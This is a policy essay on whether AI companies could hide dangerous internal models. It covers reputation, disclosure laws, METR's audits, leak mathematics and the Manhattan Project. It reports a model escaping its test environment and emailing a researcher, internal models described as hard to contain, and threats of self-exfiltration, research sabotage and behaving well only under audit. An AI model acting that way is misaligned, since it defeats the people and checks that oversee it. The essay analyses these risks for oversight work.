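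Bad publicity sometimes changes what companies do. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety documentation it had promised to publish for major models, then published a short version about three weeks later, after researchers and journalists had complained. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users objected, and the company withdrew the update within days. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but OpenAI responded faster to harm that its own customers could see than Google did to a lack of information that mattered mostly to outsiders.

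The clearest test came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling increasingly capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, the policy's new version commits the company only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

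That is very close to the mechanism that Askell (who later joined Anthropic) and her co-authors described in 2019. A serious defence of the decision is that a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But every company in a race can say this about its rivals, so the defence gives little reassurance to anyone relying on reputation to restrain them all.

Investors did not visibly object. The company was worth $380 billion when it dropped the promise, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a commentator's newsletter, and $965 billion by the end of May. Nobody knows what it would have been worth if it had kept the promise. In the accounting study, lost reputation reduced a firm's value by about a quarter, and growth this rapid could hide even a loss of that size.

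### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

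The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, MIRI president Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed. His institute had ranked Anthropic first sixteen months earlier, but a company can be safer than its competitors and still be unsafe. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

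In its announcement, the Center also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The evidence on lobbying is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who covers AI closely, describes a leaked draft bill from the company as stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. But he doubts that it was clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

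Anthropic has answered this kind of criticism in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company aims to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", Anthropic said it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

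The share sale went ahead without obvious damage. On the day the statement appeared, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range it had proposed, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% higher on their first day, even though US indexes hit seven-month lows.

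Nolan reports that the company's market value then fell from about $1.76 trillion at the first close to nearer $1 trillion by 28 November. The statement may have contributed, but there are better explanations. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) describes investors who were already worried about the debt funding new data centres, a scandal at Nvidia and an incoming Congress with many opponents of data centres.

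Even investors who care about reputation may also have had little reason to react, because Anthropic had dropped its promise in public nine months earlier and its prospectus described the risks. So the statement shows that famous critics could condemn a company without stopping its share sale, but not what would happen if they exposed a project the company had lied about.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that in July business customers were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models despite a backlash over cost and restrictions. The company has lost more support among people who work on AI safety. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Most of its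 early employees came from the AI safety community, so it may eventually find hiring harder, though this would take longer to show than a fall in its share price.

### When companies held back

Anthropic has also shown restraint. On 7 April 2026, it announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too powerful for public release. In internal tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance. An early version had escaped a restricted test environment, reached the internet and emailed the researcher in charge. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave access only to about 50 vetted partners, who could use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

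Reputation was probably one motive among several. Criminals could have used the model to attack software that Anthropic's own customers rely on, so the research on markets would predict caution here. Announcing a model too dangerous to sell also brought the company a great deal of attention. Whatever its motives, the company disclosed an ability that it could have kept quiet, which a secret project would not do.

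But the restraint applied to the release of a model Anthropic had already built. Nine weeks later, the company released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Reputation seems to influence what a company sells more than what it builds and uses internally.

Anthropic has also kept to some limits when doing so harmed the company. In early 2026 it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. A firm that cared only about its standing with powerful customers would have agreed to the military's terms. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, credits it with bold stands "at substantial cost". Staff and founders who believe in a rule may uphold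 it even when that hurts their company, but outsiders can't count on such people running every company.

### When honesty costs more than silence

Fear for its reputation can also give a company a reason to hide things. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that after Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published his worries about AI, the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Center for AI Safety based its charge against Anthropic partly on the company's public warnings. The center said that rivals are racing too, but it singled out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company. A developer that had given no warnings and made no promises would have been harder to accuse of hypocrisy.

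Suppose that a company has found a worrying ability in an internal model. Disclosing it will bring criticism that costs c. Hiding it costs L, but only if somebody finds out, which happens with probability p. A company that thinks only of its reputation will then hide the ability whenever

pL < c.

At the discovery rate of 0.3 per year used earlier, a secret has a 26% chance of coming out within a year, so the company has a reason to be honest only if exposure would cost it nearly four times as much as disclosure. Exposure might well cost that much if the company had lied to its investors. If it had hidden a danger that threatened only outsiders, the pollution studies suggest that lost reputation would add little to the legal penalty.

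## Can audits and disclosure laws reveal what a company keeps quiet?

The law can give a company stronger reasons than its reputation does to admit that its AI has a worrying ability. Fines raise the loss from exposure (L), inspections raise the chance of exposure (p), and a duty to disclose makes silence an offence.

Audits and disclosure laws work much better on what a company has declared than on what it hasn't, and most current ones include no search for undeclared models.

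### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to California's text, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The last row of the table compares the maximum penalties with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

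| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁶ training operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California | Any general-purpose model; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the company must disclose | A public safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and serious incidents within 15 days | A public safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | A public summary of training data; technical documents and serious incidents to the authorities |
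| Internal models | Covered, mainly through confidential summaries | Covered by the safety framework | Largely exempt before the company markets them |
| Inspection | No routine inspection | No routine inspection; a new state office oversees the law | The Commission, or experts it appoints |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
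| Time OpenAI would need to earn it | 40 minutes | 2 hours | 11 days |

California's SB 53 addresses internal models unusually directly. It requires a large developer to explain how it manages the risks of using its own frontier models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. But the developer writes the summary itself, and the public can't read it because the statute exempts it from public-records law. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

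An early dispute under SB 53 shows how published rules can help outsiders check a company's conduct. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply. The group built its case by comparing documents OpenAI had published. Outsiders cannot do this for a model that has no public documents.

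The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model through its programming interface or source code, and order a company to withdraw it from the market. But the AI Act mostly regulates models that a company places on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, also exclude models used purely for internal processes, but add that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A court may have to decide whether those duties apply to a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research. In any case, the Commission can't ask to test a model it doesn't know exists.

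The United States has no comparable federal statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Bills that would override the state laws, including the leaked Anthropic draft, were still proposals in November 2026.

The state fines are too small to deter a large company by themselves. At the 26% chance of exposure within a year used earlier, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $260,000. The maximum EU fine for OpenAI would be about $390 million, and its expected cost of about $100 million would be enough for a board to notice. The ban on false statements may be a stronger deterrent than California's fine. If a court found that a company had lied about its models, investors and customers would probably punish it as heavily as if it had falsified its accounts. However, a company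 that says nothing about an internal model it had no duty to report runs much less of this risk.

### Why compute thresholds miss capable models

All three laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need the most attention. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. But it is only a proxy for what the model can do, which is what legislators care about.

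In December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published evidence that compute is failing as a proxy for capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

SB 53 covers a developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold, so one such model obliges Anthropic to publish a safety framework. But the law requires the report at release and the confidential summaries about internal use only for models above the threshold. By Kaplan's account, most of the year's new Claude models would need neither. The statute counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so some of these models could still exceed the threshold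 if Kaplan counted more narrowly. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a competitor with equally efficient methods could lawfully publish none for models below the threshold.

The European threshold is ten times lower, so the stricter EU duties still apply to any of these models that used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it. Even so, better methods will reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If it falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵, the EU threshold, in just over two years.

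Kaplan's remark about outside estimates also points to a problem for enforcement. Analysts who follow these models closely could not reliably tell whether the models were above the threshold. Each developer does that calculation itself, and neither state law provides for anyone to check it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

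### What outsiders know about internal models

AI safety testing has usually focused on the period just before release, as it does for cars and medicines. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, argued in January 2025 that this is too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR wanted developers to test models for dangerous abilities before using them widely themselves, and to tell the public what precautions they were taking. It accepted that developers need not publish everything, since keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft.

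Anthropic has let METR review its internal risk reports several times. In May 2026, METR agreed with the company's February report that the risk from automated AI research was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR thought the sample and the questions were too weak to reveal much about the overall risk.

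The August report addressed a more important question, whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, which was the threshold Anthropic had set itself for AI-driven acceleration. In the public version, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From figures in the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

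"Less than two" was therefore accurate for the central estimate but misleading, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In its defence, the company said in its public report that it was less confident than before, as SiliconANGLE noted. It also disclosed an unreleased system, "Model 2", in the report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5.

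METR also carried out a much deeper investigation at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

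Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI progress could itself be dangerous. But any company could give the same reason, and readers can't judge whether it justifies a particular redaction.

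METR's access had other limits. Its staff studied records and did not ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the work Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. An earlier review had even tighter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could veto publication, though it did not do so and redacted nothing.

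Other companies have also given METR access. Bot Mutiny says that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. In an exercise in early 2026, four companies gave METR access to internal models. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of the results, says that each company confirmed that the model it shared was its most capable, and that any of them could have withdrawn without public notice. If that summary is right, METR had to take each company's word that it had no better model, and a secretive company would lie about that.

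Disclosure also takes time. METR published its findings on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the mid-July date that the August report covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, a reporting delay that seemed tolerable in 2024 would now leave about twice as much progress undisclosed.

Anthropic's plans to sell shares led it to disclose more. In early November, it said in a filing with the US securities regulator that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Investors who lose money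 can sue a company that misled them in such a filing, which is probably a greater threat than a $1 million fine.

Two weeks later, on 24 November, Axios published a more alarming account from employees at Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many staff no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Both companies may have described these models to California's emergency office, but the public would not have known.

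### The mystery of Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, a capable coding model called Ox Alpha became available for free on OpenRouter and OpenCode, two services that programmers use to access AI models. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page described the model's developer as a third party that had chosen to remain anonymous.

By the next day, a programmer named Ben Davis was "99% certain" that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM family, made by the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Li Jia's report for Wallstreetcn (2026) describes his evidence. AI models split text into fragments called tokens, and the way they split it varies by developer. Davis sent 25 prompts to Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3, and the token counts matched every time, apart from a constant difference of 75. Ox Alpha also used exactly as many tokens as another GLM model to process a set of test videos.

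Others were less sure. *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (Riley, 2026) describes a separate tool that sent the model nine probes and found that six responses matched GLM-5.3. The tool's author warned that this proved the models shared infrastructure, not that they were the same model. Some testers suspected the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports another theory that Microsoft was behind it, and says that by the weekend nobody seemed confident of anything.

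Z.ai ended the guessing about Ox Alpha on 26 August, when it identified the model as its own GLM-5.3-Flash. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that the company also said the model had run entirely on Chinese chips, without naming them. By then Ox Alpha had processed about 23 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter alone. Z.ai published the model's weights as well, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

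Davis had therefore identified the right company within a day, using only the model's responses, but outsiders could not be sure until Z.ai chose to confirm it. Until then, programmers may have sent private code to a company that the US Commerce Department had placed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, for allegedly helping to modernise China's military.

This was an easy case because Z.ai had good reason to want attention. It had tested an earlier model anonymously in February, and a week of speculation was good publicity. Fingerprinting works only when outsiders can send prompts to a model and study the replies. Before 20 August, it could not have revealed that Ox Alpha existed, and it can't reveal a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

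### Do audits deter cheating?

Some of the best evidence on audits comes from taxes. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters to randomly selected employees, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of it.

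Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that no one else reported to the tax authority, and the letter that threatened a guaranteed audit had the larger effect. Neither had any effect on income that an employer or bank had already reported, because Danes hid less than 1% of it. They hid around 40% of the income that only they reported.

AI companies' disclosures about their internal models are mostly like self-reported income. Chip makers and cloud providers know something about a developer's hardware, but no third party reports separately on what the developer's models can do, the way employers and banks report income. The Danish results suggest that random audits would make companies' disclosures more honest, and that independent records would work better where someone can find a way to create them.

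Large companies already face annual audits of their accounts, but much of their fraud still goes undetected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, and these auditors, regulators and the press examined them unusually closely. Frauds were detected about three times as often at these companies as at others. If the former Andersen clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them, only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. If the scrutiny missed some, the true share is lower.

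Under the condition used earlier, a one-in-three chance of discovery deters a company only if it would lose more than twice as much from exposure as it hopes to gain. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud in any year, so many managers evidently aren't deterred by this risk. A secret AI project might be harder to uncover than false accounts, which leave records that an auditor has a legal right to see.

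Volkswagen went further and cheated on the test itself. From 2009 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Regulators could test any of these cars as often as they liked, but they missed the deception for years.

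In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They weren't looking for fraud, but they found that both Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, while the third car, a BMW, generally did not. Californian and federal regulators followed up, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion. The risk of such a penalty did not deter the managers responsible, presumably because they did not expect anyone to catch them.

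An AI company could likewise hand over a model that behaves well only when tested, or one weaker than its best. METR wrote that the methods in its first risk-report review at Anthropic, in 2025, would not be reliable against a developer that tried to game them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to. But an audit that relies on the company's honesty can't deter a company that is willing to cheat.

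*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to study how skilled auditors would need to be. In its model, AI companies race for a valuable prize, and each decides whether to take safety precautions or skip them to go faster. Good auditors catch some of the companies that skip precautions, while bad auditors catch none. Companies can see which kind of auditor they face before they decide.

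A simplified version shows why detection matters so much. Suppose that two companies compete for a prize worth 1. If both are careful, each has an even chance, worth 0.5. If one of them skips precautions, it wins unless there is a disaster, which has a 20% chance, or unless the auditor catches it first and stops it. If the auditor catches cheats with probability d, then skipping precautions is worth

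0.8 × (1 − d).

If the auditor never catches cheating, this is 0.8, so the company does better by cheating. That is still true if the auditor catches one cheat in five, which lowers the value to 0.64. The company does better by being careful only when d is above 37.5%.

Deterrence also depends on the punishment. Suppose the auditor only makes a caught cheat slow down to the careful company's speed. The cheat then still has an even chance of the prize, so cheating is worth 0.8 × (1 − d) + 0.5d. That is never less than the 0.5 that an honest company expects, even if the auditor catches every cheat. So an audit that only requires a company to start following the rules gives it no reason to follow them beforehand.

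Governments can also make auditing worse by paying auditors for each violation they find. If good auditors deter cheating, they find few violations and earn little, so they stop investing in better tools and companies can safely cheat again. Bova and colleagues recommend that governments instead pay auditors by default and withhold the money only when evidence emerges that an auditor missed something it should have caught. The government would then need its own way to discover what the auditors missed, which for frontier AI means employing people about as skilled as the auditors.

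The model's main simulations have 50 companies, and the benefit of good incentives shrinks when only about ten dominate the market. Fewer than that dominate frontier AI. The model also assumes that the government can force every company to accept an auditor before deploying an advanced system, so a company that builds one but never deploys it would never have to let an auditor in.

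## Are there too few skilled people, and would they keep quiet?

An auditor can't test a model that nobody has disclosed, but the people who built it know it exists. Two claims about those people often appear together, though they are in tension. One is that so few people can build a frontier model that a secret project could never find enough staff. The other is that it could find them, but only by recruiting visibly and trusting many people not to talk. A project that needs 2,000 people would be harder to staff and easier to notice than one that needs 20.

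### How many people could build a frontier model?

The size of the talent pool depends on whom one counts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives a range from thousands, for the technical staff of frontier AI companies, who already do this work, to tens of millions, for all software engineers and everyone employed by AI chip companies. Many in the larger group would need years to learn the work. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

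A single strong model needs only a small part of that pool. In a 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Johnston and Zegart counted 356 authors on the seven main papers of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Only 31 people appeared on all seven. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model had 265 authors, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Google credits people more freely, and its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. Author lists are a rough guide to staffing, since they can include people who helped for a few weeks and leave out those who built the data centre. But they suggest a few hundred specialists can produce a model close to the frontier, perhaps with a core of a few dozen.

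If the pool holds 30,000 people, DeepSeek's authors are about 1% of it. A rich company or a government could surely recruit that many. Scarcity is a much bigger obstacle for a sect or a criminal gang. Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained chemists, but chemists are far more common than people who have trained a frontier model, and few chemists could earn millions of dollars a year elsewhere.

A ban would shrink the pool of willing researchers. Scher guesses that if an international agreement made frontier research a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If the number of willing researchers fell in proportion, 30,000 would become 300 to 3,000. That is still enough to staff one company the size of DeepSeek, but they would be spread across many countries and employers, and a recruiter would have to identify them without alerting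 researchers who weren't willing.

The United States has some influence over whether Chinese-born researchers who work there join a project in China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes researchers from China as one of the largest groups of contributors to leading AI work at American companies and universities. But China can also staff a frontier laboratory largely from home. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 had never held a post outside China.

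### Would anyone notice the hiring?

DeepSeek's recent growth shows how much recruitment can reveal. In June 2026 the company announced on social media that it would at least double the staff of every department, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). It advertised 33 kinds of post, including jobs building a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). In September one team leader advertised about 150 more openings. Anyone reading the adverts could tell roughly how fast the company was growing and where it planned to install its chips.

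However, DeepSeek wanted applicants to find it. An established developer can also staff a new project with existing employees, without advertising any jobs.

Visible evidence does not help much if people don't look at it. DeepSeek published papers and open weights throughout 2024, and specialists followed them, but its V3 and R1 models still surprised much of Silicon Valley early the next year. A company that publishes nothing therefore has a good chance of surprising its competitors too.

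Researchers can also give away a secret project by dropping out of public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Because the AI talent pool is fairly small, an intelligence agency could watch for leading researchers who stop publishing or leave their jobs without explanation. This would have worked better ten years ago, when most of them published freely. Frontier companies now keep so much of their research private that a lack of publications is weak evidence of a secret project.

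### How likely is a leak?

The more people know a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Suppose that n people know, and that each has the same small chance q of disclosing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that the secret comes out within T years is then

p = 1 − e^(−nqT).

This is the earlier discovery formula, with nq in place of the discovery rate r. The table gives the chance of a leak within one year.

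| Yearly chance that each person talks (q) | 20 people | 200 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 245 in a million | 0.5% | 4.8% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |

A project of 200 people is therefore either very leaky or almost perfectly safe from leaks, depending on how likely each person is to talk, which nobody has measured for AI researchers. The discovery rate of 0.3 per year used as an example in earlier sections would require each of the 200 to have a 0.15% chance of talking each year.

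The two smaller values of q come from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the best-known attempt to estimate the number. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that conspiracies on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon have collapsed. He worked backwards from three real secrets that insiders had exposed. The lowest estimate came from PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 after about six years. Grimes assumed that the secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out within that time, and that all 30,000 of the agency's employees knew it. That makes 180,000 person-years of secrecy, and

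ln 2 / 180,000 ≈ 3.9 in a million.

Grimes's own formula differs slightly and gives 4.09 in a million. The figure for the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, is almost the same. The figure for a scandal over faulty forensic evidence at the FBI is 245 in a million, about 60 times as high.

Grimes deliberately used the lowest figure because it favoured the conspirators. If a moon-landing hoax would collapse even when people were extremely good at keeping secrets, it would collapse faster in reality. But the same figure, which Grimes offered as a lower bound rather than a best guess, makes a 200-person AI project look almost certain to stay hidden. Most of the NSA's staff probably didn't know PRISM existed. If only 300 people knew enough to expose it, the estimate rises to about 0.04% per person per year, and a 200-person project would have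 about an 8% chance of a leak each year.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes this criticism of the headcounts and several others. Three cases are very few, and they have little in common. (The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals.) All three secrets also came out, and nobody can count the secrets that never did, which makes people seem more likely to talk than they are. The headcounts therefore bias q downward while the choice of cases biases it upward, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

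The mathematics also has problems. Soon after publication, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that the equations were wrong for groups whose size changes. By those equations, a secret could become less likely to have leaked as time passed. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this and noted that the results for groups of constant size still stood. But the formula for constant groups is odd too. It treats the chance that at least one person talks in a year as a yearly rate, so the rate can never exceed 1, and even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. For 200 people at q = 0.5%, Grimes's formula gives a 47% chance of a leak within a year instead of 63%. At his own tiny q the two formulas agree, so the error matters much less than the choice of q.

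The He Jiankui case provides a small check from science. About 60 outsiders knew or suspected what he was doing, and they kept quiet. If all of them had known for a year, there would have been a 74% chance of all 60 staying silent even at q = 0.5%. The case suggests that scientists rarely expose a colleague, but we can't tell from it whether q is nearer 0.5% or 4 in a million.

Recruiters also have to approach people who say no. If only one candidate in three accepts, hiring 200 staff means revealing at least part of the secret to 600 people. The 400 who refuse know less than the staff, but they have no job to lose by talking.

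A leak might not expose the project, though. Hagen points out that confessions and rumours often fail to convince anyone, particularly without documents.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the largest secret programme of the Second World War, challenges the idea that big secrets always come out. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and cost about $2 billion. The American public did not learn its purpose until 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

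Most of the 125,000 people did not know the secret. Operators at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, spent months adjusting dials without being told what the plant produced. If all 125,000 had known for three years, even Grimes's lowest rate would have given a 78% chance of a leak. Suppose instead that 1,000 people knew they were helping to build an atomic bomb. At q = 0.5%, the chance that all of them would keep it from the public for three years would have been about one in three million. At q = 0.05%, it would have been 22%. So unless the project was extremely lucky, its informed staff were much less likely to tell the public than the bottom row of the table assumes.

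They did talk, but what they said rarely spread far. Security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked classified information. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press described a secret town in New Mexico run by J. Robert Oppenheimer, but it had only rumours about the town's purpose. The government had asked editors not to write about atomic research, and in wartime most complied.

Soviet intelligence did far better than the American press. At least four people at the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb, passed information to Moscow. The most valuable was probably the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who described the plutonium bomb in detail weeks before its first test. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied that design. If Los Alamos had about 3,000 staff over two years, four spies would be a rate of about 0.07% per person per year, more than 150 times Grimes's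 lowest figure. At that rate, a project of 200 people would have about a 12% chance each year of a member passing its secrets to a rival.

The effect of a leak depends on who hears it. A newspaper that learns of a dangerous project will usually publish, which brings in regulators, customers and voters. A rival government may prefer to say nothing and copy the work. Stalin used what his spies sent him about the American programme to build his own bomb sooner, and did not expose the programme or try to stop it. A similar leak about dangerous AI could be worse than none, because it could turn one secret project into two. It would help only if the rival would rather stop the project than copy it, as it might if both sides had signed a treaty.

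The project also had advantages that few companies could match, including army guards, press censorship and staff who mostly believed they were racing Nazi Germany. An American AI company today would have to keep its secret despite a free press and employees who can resign whenever they like.

### What happens to AI employees who speak out?

Some employees have already spoken out despite personal loss or risk. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, risking nearly $2 million in shares. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns and that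 ordinary whistleblower laws did not help. Those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal.

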